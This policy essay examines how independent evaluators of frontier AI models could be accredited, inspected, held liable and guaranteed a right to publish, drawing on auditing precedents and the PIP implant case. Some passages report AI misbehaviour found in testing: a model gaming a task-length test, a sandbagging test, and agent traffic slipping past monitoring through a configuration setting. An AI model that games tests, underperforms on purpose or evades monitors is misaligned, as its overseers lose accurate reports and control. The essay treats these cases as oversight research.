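Britain is starting with individual practitioners. According to Brown, its Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap, published in September 2025, committed £11 million to an innovation fund and set up a group to prepare a code of ethics and a skills framework for a future AI assurance profession. Starting with practitioners makes sense because accreditation bodies need agreed methods to assess firms against, and few exist for AI. Training and ethics can improve while those methods develop. Several organisations already certify individuals, including Brown's own firm, BABL AI, but a certificate cannot protect an employee whose firm depends on a developer for access from that developer's influence.

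The AICPA, the professional body for accountants in the United States, has partnered with the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC). Desai explains that their offering combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1. In the examination, an accountant reports on a company's controls over areas such as data security. The certification involves technical tests of AI agents. Testers repeat these tests every quarter, which suits software that changes often. The offering is probably more useful to businesses buying AI agents than to a government worried about biological weapons.

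Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", closer to the PCAOB, that could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published reviews of audit quality. These reviews could start without a new law if developers let reviewers see confidential files. Revoking accreditation would matter much less without legislation, because Orrin can release a model without an accredited evaluator's report.

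### Inspecting one evaluation

Suppose Orrin's safety framework treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least 30% of 80 hacking tasks. Fernhill reports that the model solved 20 of them, or 25%. An inspector then asks for the test plan, the full logs, the scoring rules and every draft of the report.

The inspector would first check how hard Fernhill tried to draw out the model's abilities. The plan called for ten attempts per task, but according to the logs Fernhill made only two, because Orrin gave it four days. If the model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it will solve that task 36% of the time with two attempts and 89% of the time with ten. Fernhill's result may be accurate for two attempts, but it does not show that the model cannot do the task. Deloitte's small sample was a similar failing.

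Next, the inspector would read a random sample of the failed runs and, if it turned up problems, the rest of them. Suppose both attempts at eight tasks failed because the test computer crashed. Without those tasks, the model solved 20 of 72, or 28%. Suppose the automated scorer also rejected correct solutions to three other tasks because of their formatting. Counting those brings the result to 23 of 72, or 32%. This is above Orrin's threshold, so the published result was on the wrong side of it, which could happen without anyone acting dishonestly.

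Omitted results are harder to find, because an evaluator can leave them out of the logs too. The inspector should compare the logs with Orrin's usage records, which show how often Fernhill called the model. Suppose this comparison reveals a second round of tests, in which a version trained not to refuse harmful requests solved far more tasks. Fernhill may have had a good reason to exclude those results, but its report should have mentioned the tests.

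Finally, the inspector would compare the draft Orrin reviewed with the published report. Brundage and colleagues want developers to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. That standard would allow correcting a model's name, but not replacing "we had too little time to rule out much better performance" with "performance was below the threshold". Fernhill should record who requested each change and why. The inspector would need a legal right to see drafts, because OpenAI, for example, treats their content as confidential.

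Most of this work needs only Fernhill's files and Orrin's records, so it could go ahead even after Orrin withdrew the model. The PCAOB has to inspect a sample of audits because there are thousands of them, but so few organisations evaluate frontier models that an inspectorate could review every major report. Evaluators would then have no reason to save their best work for the files they expected an inspector to choose.

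### Immature methods, small evaluators and capture

Accreditation could lock evaluators into today's methods. An evaluator accredited for a fixed set of tasks might keep using it after models had learned to solve every task, because a better set would need new approval. Accreditation should therefore cover lasting practices, such as keeping complete logs, justifying the choice of tests and reporting uncertainty, and leave specific tests to evaluators. Inspectors could then judge whether a test was suitable when the evaluator used it.

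Inspections can also reveal that a standard itself is bad. In 2006, PCAOB inspectors concluded that the first standard for auditing financial controls made audits inefficient and too expensive. The board replaced it in November 2007, which was quick for accounting but would be slow for AI.

The cost of accreditation is a bigger problem for small evaluators. A large consultancy can spread the paperwork across hundreds of clients, while Fernhill has 25 staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiers of accreditation and endorsements for specialties, so a small team of biologists would not have to prove it could assess cybersecurity. The clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would accredit new evaluators and help fund them. These measures should reduce paperwork without lowering the standard of evidence, because a weak test for biological weapons is just as misleading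 when a small organisation runs it.

The most serious objection to an AI inspectorate is that it could be captured, and the PCAOB's recent history makes this hard to dismiss even if the suspicions about its 2025 reports are wrong. Giving government final approval over standards, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, would give the inspectorate authority but also let politicians weaken it. Evaluators could also influence it from inside, since most qualified inspectors would have worked for an evaluator. Inspectors should not review a former employer's files for several years after leaving. The inspectorate should also publish how many draft findings it dropped after an evaluator objected, and why, so that readers could tell whether a sudden improvement like EY's came from better work or weaker inspection.

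## Liability for negligent certification: PIP breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

Even if an inspectorate is weak or captured, victims of a careless evaluation might be able to sue the evaluator. The threat of damages could make evaluators more careful, but it could also drive them out of the market. Europe's longest test of such claims concerns TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that failed to notice fraud in breast implants made by the French company PIP.

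### What the certifier missed

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants around the world for almost two decades. European law required implant makers to obtain a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has designated to certify products. Makers chose and paid their own notified bodies, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland.

TÜV's job was mainly to audit PIP's quality system, the procedures meant to keep its products consistent and safe. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined finished implants or business records. PIP had declared that it used an approved medical gel, but it filled many implants with a cheap one it made from industrial silicone. Its staff hid the evidence before TÜV's visits.

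The scandal broke after France's medicines agency inspected PIP in March 2010. The implants were rupturing unusually often, and PIP had used the unapproved gel to save money, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper. PIP went bankrupt and couldn't pay damages, so the women sought compensation from TÜV, as Courthouse News reports.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* describes a large and sophisticated fraud and points out that French criminal courts treated TÜV as one of its victims. That does not settle the civil claims, because a certifier that was deceived may still have been negligent.

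### Opposite answers in Germany and France

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came to light. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* explains that German courts had until then rejected every such claim, but that Germany's Federal Court of Justice seemed open to accepting one. The German court first asked the EU court what a notified body had to do.

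The EU court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps if there was evidence that a device might not comply. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, note that the court said the role of notified bodies was meant to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could sue.

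The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because nothing showed that TÜV had ignored such evidence. In 2020 it accepted that a notified body can be liable to patients if it breaks its duties, and sent another claim back to a lower court. Claimants in Germany therefore have to prove a specific failure by the notified body.

French courts disagreed with one another for years before holding TÜV liable:

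- In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable, whether or not PIP had deceived it.
- In July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that ruling in 2018 and sent the case to Paris.
- In a second case, covering 20,000 victims in 14 countries, a Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay each plaintiff €3,000, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*.
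- In February 2021 the Aix court awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) described this as the first time an appeal court had held TÜV liable over PIP.
- In May 2021 the Paris appeal court also held TÜV liable. It awarded compensation to several hundred victims but rejected many other claims, Le Quotidien du Médecin reports. TÜV's lawyer argued that the decision contradicted both the Schmitt ruling and a January 2021 judgment from Versailles.

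The Cour de cassation has since reviewed four appeal rulings and definitively confirmed TÜV's liability. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the judges found that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance.

The main disagreement is over whether TÜV should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made. The Aix court thought it should have, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). But TÜV would have found this only by checking PIP's business records, which notified bodies had no general duty to read. The court's view is more convincing, because an auditor of a manufacturer's quality system should check what goes into the product. EU law has since filled part of the gap by requiring notified bodies to visit makers of such devices unannounced at least once every five years.

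A developer could similarly deceive an evaluator by submitting a safer version of a model than the one it releases. The evaluator could detect this by rerunning a few tests through an ordinary customer account after the release. A court might well find an evaluator negligent for skipping such an easy check.

The damages can be large. In February 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555 each, and their lawyers called the award a benchmark for other cases (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). At that rate, 20,000 victims would receive about €331 million, more than ten times what RINA had paid over the *Erika*.

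### To whom a certifier owes a duty of care

In many legal systems, victims who sue a certifier must show both that it was careless and that it owed them a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them. Unlike the client, most victims have no contract with the certifier.

*Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) is the classic American case. The accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent, and supplied 32 signed copies for it to show to lenders. One lender, Ultramares, lost its money and sued the accountants. Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court held that they could be liable to Ultramares for fraud but not for negligence, because one careless mistake could otherwise make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

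In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), Caparo had relied on audited accounts when it bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics business, and then took it over. Caparo claimed that the accounts showed a profit when Fidelity had actually made a loss. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the auditor owed Caparo no duty of care, because Parliament required audits so that shareholders could supervise directors, not to help investors choose shares. The judges also said that a duty normally arises only when the harm is foreseeable, the parties' relationship is close enough, and it is fair, just and reasonable to impose one.

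Both of those cases were about lost money, and courts are more willing to protect people from injury. In 1995 the House of Lords refused to hold a classification society liable to the owners of cargo lost when a ship sank after the society's surveyor had passed it. In 1998 the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as airworthy owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed.

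People injured in an AI-assisted attack would be more like the passenger, and a company whose data a model destroyed would be more like the cargo owners. However, victims might never have used the model or heard of its evaluator, and a criminal's deliberate act might come between the evaluation and the harm, so a court could easily find the connection too remote. Legislators could prevent years of argument by stating whom the evaluation is meant to protect, as the EU court did for medical devices.

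### The FRONTIER Act's immunity clause

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that six members from both parties introduced on 23 July, takes the opposite approach to the French courts. It would require the largest AI developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private evaluator with a government licence. With one narrow exception, nobody could sue an IVO over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed.

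The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The exception covers death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. That definition requires an intentional act with a wrongful purpose, without justification and in disregard of a known or obvious risk. Claimants would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They also could not demand the IVO's documents until a court had considered a request to dismiss the case, so they would have to allege intent before seeing them.

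An IVO that had followed the bill's requirements and the regulator's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Nobody could sue an IVO over damage to property alone, even if it had acted wilfully. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting their findings, but its fines for breaking the verification rules apply only to developers, so the main penalty for an IVO is losing its licence.

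The threshold creates a strange gap. If an IVO's negligence contributed to an accident, the injured people could try to sue under ordinary law if there were 30 of them, but not if there were 300.

Representative Lori Trahan, one of the original sponsors, has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised version still relies on IVOs. Its summary of the bill does not mention immunity, so the clause may or may not have survived.

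### Whether evaluators need immunity

Immunity could persuade more organisations to become IVOs. Policy Gradients, which supports the bill, praises it for drawing on the expertise and capacity of industry specialists, but few specialists would risk billion-dollar liability for an ordinary fee. Insurance might not solve this. American state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

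Liability could also drive away the wrong evaluators. A wealthy consultancy has the most to lose in court, so it would leave before a small firm with few assets. Evaluators who stayed might fill their reports with vague warnings to protect themselves. After a disaster, a jury might think an ambiguous test result had been an obvious warning.

On the other hand, immunity gives IVOs less reason to be careful where mistakes do the most damage. DeFond and colleagues thought that the fear of lawsuits helped American auditors resist their clients, and an immune IVO would lose that protection against pressure from developers. An IVO that ignored an obvious warning sign, as the French courts found TÜV had done, would not be liable unless it had also intended to do wrong.

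The argument about entry supports some limit on liability, but not one this broad. A firm that fears being sued for an honest mistake does not need protection from claims that it wilfully ignored a danger to other people's property.

Immunity would matter less if victims could rely on the developer to pay. The developers that would need an IVO have earned more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, so they are less likely than PIP to go bankrupt over a $1 billion claim. A larger disaster could still bankrupt some of them, and victims would then have nobody else to sue.

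### An evaluator with $20 million

Even without immunity, liability may have little effect on an evaluator that cannot pay damages. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell.

Suppose Fernhill has $20 million in assets and is testing a model for Orrin. If the model is released without further tests, there is a 2% chance it will cause a $1 billion loss. More tests would cost $1 million and cut that chance to 1%, reducing the expected loss by $10 million, so Fernhill should run them.

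Suppose also that courts always trace the loss to Fernhill and hold it liable only if it skipped the tests. If $p$ is the chance of a disaster when Fernhill is careless, $L$ the loss and $A$ its assets, carelessness costs Fernhill on average

$$p \times \min(L, A) = 0.02 \times \$20\text{ million} = \$400{,}000$$

This is less than the tests cost, so liability alone does not give Fernhill enough reason to run them. Fernhill would need $50 million in assets before the tests paid for themselves, or $100 million if courts traced only half of such losses. Its owners could also weaken the threat of liability by regularly taking profits out of the firm.

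The table shows how other rules would change the result.

| Rule | Average cost to Fernhill of skipping the tests | Worth spending $1 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | $0 | No |
| Full liability, no insurance | $400,000 | No |
| Compulsory $1 billion insurance, same premium for everyone | $0 | No |
| Compulsory $1 billion insurance, premium based on the tests run | $20 million | Yes |
| Liability capped at $100 million and fully insured, premium based on the tests run | $2 million | Yes |
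| Liability only for departing from a stated method, no insurance | $400,000 if the method includes the tests, otherwise $0 | No |

Compulsory insurance encourages evaluators to be careful only if the insurer can tell a careful evaluator from a careless one. If it can't, insurance weakens that incentive, because Fernhill no longer risks even its own $20 million. The victims would still be much better off, since the insurer could pay them the full loss.

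A premium that reflected the whole risk would give Fernhill a strong reason to run the tests, but if it skipped them, it could never afford the $20 million premium for one release. Courts also make mistakes, so even a careful Fernhill would pay some premium for $1 billion of cover, if any insurer would sell it.

A liability cap makes the risk easier to insure, but it protects Fernhill only if the cap is lower than what Fernhill could otherwise lose. A $100 million cap could keep a large consultancy from being ruined and still give it a reason to test carefully. Victims of a $1 billion disaster would recover at most a tenth of their loss from the evaluator, so the developer would have to remain liable for the rest.

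Evaluators would have the most certainty if they could be found negligent only for departing from a stated method. If Fernhill promised ten attempts at each hacking task and made only two, a court could see the breach without deciding what good AI testing requires. But evaluators would have a reason to promise very little, so a regulator or accreditation body would have to approve the method. The method would also have to require evaluators to follow up warning signs. Otherwise, a certifier in TÜV's position could defend itself by pointing out that it was never required to read the purchase records.

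A combination would probably work best, with evaluators liable, up to an insured cap, for departing from an approved method or ignoring an obvious warning. A cap of about $50 million might be realistic, since CSIS reports that specialist AI insurance policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. With that cap and the figures above, skipping the tests would cost Fernhill about as much as running them, so the cap would be barely high enough to deter it.

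### Insuring developers instead of licensing verifiers

The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes replacing developer-chosen independent verification organizations (IVOs) with compulsory liability insurance for developers. Its main argument is that an IVO chosen and paid by a developer may profit from being lenient, while an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money.

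The insurer could still hire evaluators, but it would want them to be accurate. If Fernhill found a dangerous flaw in Orrin's model, the insurer could raise the premium or refuse cover until Orrin repaired it. Orrin could look for a more lenient insurer, but that insurer would have to pay if its leniency proved a mistake.

There are successful precedents. CSIS notes that American fire insurers founded the organisation that drafts many of the country's fire codes, and that car insurers funded an institute whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades.

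The strongest objection is that insurers cannot yet price the risk. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment that generative AI fails three of the nine standard tests of insurability outright. Insurers have too little data on how often losses happen, cannot put a reliable limit on the largest loss, and know much less than their customers about the systems they would insure. One faulty model could also harm thousands of policyholders at once, but insurers normally rely on most customers not claiming at the same time.

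Current limits on insurance bring back the judgment-proof problem. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover. An insurer that has promised $50 million towards a $1 billion disaster has little reason to care about the other $950 million. CSIS suggests a federal backstop for the largest losses, like the American scheme for nuclear accidents. This would make victims more likely to be compensated, but taxpayers might then carry the risk that insurers were supposed to control.

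Insurers would still need evaluators to check what developers tell them, which is why CSIS wants governments to license IVOs. Lawmakers could therefore combine the two proposals by letting the insurer choose the IVO. They could start with the amount of cover insurers already sell and increase it as data on losses accumulate.

Insurers also have a reason to prevent only the harms they might have to pay for. If a developer's own AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, investigators could probably trace the attack, and the insurer would expect a claim. But if a terrorist used a model to help design a biological weapon, investigators might never learn that the model was involved. An insurer would gain little from testing for that risk, so governments would still have to pay for the tests.

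## The evaluator's contractual right to publish

The public benefits from a test only if someone outside the developer learns the result, no matter who pays for the test. Evaluators usually see a developer's secrets under a contract that limits what they may publish, so the developer can prevent a bad result from being published without asking anyone to change it.

Suppose developers commission 100 evaluations, 20 of which find a serious problem, and block publication of 15 of those 20. Even if every published report were accurate, only five of the 85 that readers see, about 6%, would describe a serious problem, compared with 20% of all the evaluations.

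### How a contract can silence an evaluator

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. One excerpt lets testers publish non-commercial research based on their work, but only after OpenAI approves the text in writing, and it sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer. An evaluator could finish its report before a model's release and still be waiting for approval afterwards, when the report can no longer affect the decision to release.

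The same excerpt treats anything a tester produces with a non-public model as confidential. A model counts as non-public if the general public does not have access to that version on the proposed publication date. Evaluators often test early versions, or versions without safeguards, that are never released to the public. Their results can therefore stay confidential even after OpenAI releases the finished model. Results from models that OpenAI uses only internally can also stay confidential.

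Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but a finding about a two-year-old model is mostly of historical interest. A third makes the agreement's terms confidential, so an evaluator bound by it would need permission to tell readers what the contract prevented it from saying.

OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that were published after such a review. Evaluators can clearly get approval, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has ever refused it. To its credit, OpenAI published these terms, and the excerpts contain no non-disparagement clause. Such a clause would be harsher than a confidentiality clause because it restricts opinions as well as information. It could stop Fernhill from criticising Orrin's safety decisions even when all the evidence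 was public.

A developer can also limit publication of an evaluator's findings to its own report, where it chooses what to include. Apollo's tests of GPT-5.5, described in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), show how much this choice can matter. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might block its release, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. The model still answered correctly, but its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of samples, compared with none in the comparison condition. OpenAI reported both findings, but a summary that mentioned only the correct answers would have been much too reassuring, even though it was true.

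### AEF-1 and the evaluators who use it

Evaluators have tried to set better terms themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members test AI models, has a standard called *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The version that Kalkar and colleagues cite dates from December 2025.

The standard's conditions apply to each evaluation separately. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* summarises them, evaluators need at least the freedom to put any query to the model, and ideally access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They should decide the evaluation's scope and methods and how to present the results.

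SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped to develop AEF-1 and has adopted it. Its published practices show how an evaluator can apply the standard's conditions on conflicts of interest and publication:

- It discloses in every public report whether it received funding for the assessment, along with other potential conflicts. It never accepts funding that depends on the results.
- It shows developers its draft so that they can identify confidential business information. They have no authority to redact a result because it is unfavourable.
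- If it redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also tells readers if its access was insufficient.

SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that its findings aren't taken out of context. It did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but it promises a separate report only where it considers public disclosure appropriate. METR also published its own summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

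No developer appears to have adopted AEF-1 as a whole. SecureBio follows the standard in every assessment and tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, so OpenAI is at least willing to work with an evaluator that uses the standard. But SecureBio does not explain how its practices fit with contracts like those OpenAI published, which require OpenAI to approve the text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits on redaction. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the developer could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

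### What developers promise

Developers' general guidance is vaguer about publication than about testing. The Frontier Model Forum expects evaluators to sign confidentiality agreements and receive only the information they need. It also asks them to report their results comprehensively, but doesn't give them a right to do so publicly. It leaves rules for sharing findings to future work.

OpenAI's 2026 guidance is much more precise about what a good report contains. Evaluators should explain what claim they tested, which version of the model and how much computing power they used, and how they checked for distorted results. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 shows why readers need these details. The model initially appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours once METR excluded successes that came from gaming the test.

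OpenAI makes these disclosures subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns". It sets no deadline for reviewing drafts and no limits on redaction, so a developer could follow all the guidance and still withhold the report.

Individual agreements vary more than the guidance suggests. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the 2026 incident at OpenAI, they published an account of their methods, their limited access and the significance of the redactions. But OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The review of drafts also helped the investigators, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to address limitations in earlier versions, which extended their time on site from two days to six. A good contract should keep such exchanges but remove the developer's veto.

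### Drafting a protected right

A contract between Orrin and Fernhill could protect publication with the following terms:

1. Before testing starts, Fernhill announces the evaluation's purpose and dates.
2. Orrin has ten working days to correct factual errors in Fernhill's draft and request redactions. Fernhill publishes the full report within 30 days of sending the draft. If Orrin releases the model sooner, Fernhill may publish its main conclusions that day.
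3. Orrin may request redactions only to protect trade secrets, legally privileged material, third parties' confidential information, or details that would help someone misuse a model or defeat a safeguard.
4. An arbiter whom neither side can dismiss settles disputes within five working days.
5. Fernhill may disclose every limit on its scope, time and access, as well as the reason for each redaction and its effect on the conclusions.
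6. Orrin may not withdraw access, withhold payment or end the contract because of Fernhill's findings.
7. Orrin may not sue Fernhill or its staff for testing and reporting in good faith.

The time limits are a matter of judgment, but they should be short because models and safeguards change quickly. Publication should also be the default, so that Fernhill can publish if Orrin does not reply to the draft. Under an approval clause, Orrin could block publication by not replying.

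The early announcement lets readers see when a report is missing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* considers a weaker arrangement in which the developer could block the findings but could not stop the evaluator from disclosing the purpose and dates of its work. In the example of 100 evaluations, readers would at least know that 15 reports were missing. But people might take the fact that an evaluation happened as a sign of safety. If a developer keeps a veto, the evaluator should be free to announce that the developer used it.

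The list of grounds for redaction leaves out Amodei's "commercially sensitive" because almost any bad finding could cost a developer sales. His exception for unfavourable findings helps, but someone would have to judge why the developer wanted a passage removed. It is easier to judge whether a competitor could use the information to build a better model. This rule would still allow some frustrating redactions, because much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's October 2026 assessment might qualify as trade secrets.

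The arbiter would need to see the disputed passages, so it should have the technical knowledge to understand them and the security to store them safely. The arbitration authority that Kalkar and colleagues propose for access disputes could also do this job. While the arbiter considers a passage, Fernhill should publish the rest of the report. Otherwise, Orrin could delay the whole report by disputing one paragraph.

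The note on limits should specify what the evaluators could not do, because readers learn little from "access was limited." In their investigation, for example, METR and Redwood could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Evaluators should also explain what their tests were meant to show. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* points out that some evaluations represent typical users and others malicious ones, so a reassuring result for typical users may not apply to malicious ones.

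### Legal protection for good-faith research

The promise not to sue is a kind of safe harbour, a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Cybersecurity has a precedent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and commit not to take legal action over it.

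The contract should protect Fernhill if it makes an honest mistake about the agreed scope, provided that it stops and tells Orrin once it realises. If the protection ended whenever Fernhill went beyond that scope, its staff might stop investigating just as they found something unexpected. The protection should not cover deliberate theft of model weights or needless damage to Orrin's systems.

Fernhill's contract with Orrin doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies whose computers the tests might affect, so it can't protect Fernhill from them. Researchers who test models without a contract also get no protection, including many who asked for it in the 2024 open letter. Developers could extend the promise to them in a public policy. Work by Longpre and colleagues, cited in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also proposes a technical safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers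 from losing their accounts. But a developer can rewrite its own policy, so only legislation would give researchers lasting protection.

Individual employees need protection too, because Fernhill's managers may want to avoid a dispute with Orrin. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators' staff be able to report serious concerns to the authorities without retaliation from either the developer or their own employer. Contracts should include an exception to confidentiality for such reports.

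### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Developers can fairly object that some findings would help attackers. In March 2026, METR found that changing one setting in Anthropic's systems could relabel an AI agent's traffic so that it avoided monitoring entirely. Publishing that finding before the flaw was fixed would have shown readers how to evade the monitor.

The evaluator should write two versions of its report. In the example of Orrin's filter that fails in Swahili, Fernhill would send the full version to a regulator, perhaps at the same time as it sent Orrin the draft. The public version could at first say only that the filter had a serious weakness and that Orrin had to fix it by a given date. Once Orrin had fixed the filter, Fernhill could name the language and publish the failure rate, but still withhold the dangerous answers.

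This delay need not be long. When METR identified another flaw, which had left some agents' activity unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. If Orrin had not repaired its filter by the deadline, the arbiter could allow a short extension, but the public should still learn that the weakness remained unfixed.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes sending a largely unredacted report to government only in particularly serious cases. It would be better to send the full version of every report, so that the regulator could compare it with the redacted one and see whether the developer, Orrin, was using security as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. The evaluator, Fernhill, would also not have to decide whether a finding was serious enough to justify reporting its client. The regulator would have to store the reports securely, since a collection of every developer's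 weaknesses would be an attractive target.

Two versions do not solve every case. If a model's weights are public, nobody can fix the copies already downloaded, and even saying that the model can help design a weapon would tell attackers which one to use. Evaluators should consult others before publishing such a conclusion. SecureBio already checks dangerous biological information against a set of material that models should refuse to provide, or consults people from academia, civil society and governments. The developer should have a say, but not the final decision, because it also has a commercial reason to prefer silence.

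### When the developer can refuse the next engagement

A right to publish protects a report that Fernhill has decided to write, but Fernhill may soften its own draft to keep Orrin's business. Readers would then see no redaction, and the arbiter would have no dispute to settle. An evaluator can soften a report even when no company has a right of approval, as METR did when it chose to leave out some unflattering claims about the companies in its pilot.

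*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* offers some evidence that controlling the content of an evaluation is not enough to make evaluators independent. It examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. Evaluators were at most partially independent when they controlled the design of their tests but not the funding, computing power and model access they depended on. This is partly true by definition, because the study counts secure access as part of independence. But it also cites the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that dependence on industry resources puts pressure on researchers even without explicit censorship.

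The ban on retaliation would help while the contract lasted. If Orrin cut off Fernhill's access the day after a critical report, the arbiter could order Orrin to restore it. A refusal to renew would be much harder to challenge, because Orrin could say it wanted a cheaper evaluator or different expertise, and this might be true. A contract could require Orrin to publish its reasons if it dropped Fernhill within a year of a critical report. That would make retaliation more embarrassing, but Fernhill would still lose the work.

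A guaranteed term covering several releases would postpone this threat, and assignment by a neutral body would largely remove it.

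## What European Union law requires of outside AI evaluators

A law can set terms for every developer, including terms that a developer would not accept in a contract with an evaluator. The European Union's AI Act does this to some extent. A code of practice under the Act sets out when developers of the most capable models should bring in outside evaluators, and EU officials can also test these models. For some high-risk AI systems, the Act relies on notified bodies, the kind of private certifier that missed the fraud at PIP. The EU's most specific independence rules are in another law, the Digital Services Act, and apply to auditors of large online platforms.

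### What the code of practice asks for

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developers of models with systemic risk to test them and reduce the risks, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers them, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. In 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators, and Meta refused to sign.

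Before releasing a model, a signatory must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, both the developer's own staff and "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" must test the model. The code does not require external evaluators if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the developer searches for an evaluator but fails to appoint one.

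According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, the first draft named the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, as one possible tester. In the final version, the developer chooses the evaluator and explains its choice to the AI Office.

To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect the developer's confidential information. Under the code, evaluators are independent if they have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and are free from its control when reaching conclusions.

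That definition is hard to apply. Fernhill, the invented evaluator that earns 40% of its income from the developer Orrin, would not meet it on any reasonable reading. METR charges nothing for its evaluations, but it relies on developers for access, which is arguably operational dependence. If the AI Office counted that as dependence, no evaluator that needed a developer's permission to test an unreleased model would qualify.

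The AI Office is trying to make the definition more precise. In July 2026 it showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The experts were generally positive but raised some concerns and suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. Published scores could become a simple form of accreditation, though the AI Office says its views may change.

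### Access, time and publication

The code is better on access than any of the rules from other industries. Developers should give evaluators, where appropriate, access to the model's internal workings, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also provide relevant training data, past test results, computing power and engineering help. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. Developers may not store or analyse evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, so they can't use the tests to learn what an evaluator is looking for.

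Words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" still give developers a lot of discretion, and the 20 days are an example rather than a minimum. But a developer that allowed only five days would have to tell the AI Office, because its report on the model must describe the access and resources that outside evaluators received. Alternatively, the evaluators can give the AI Office this information themselves.

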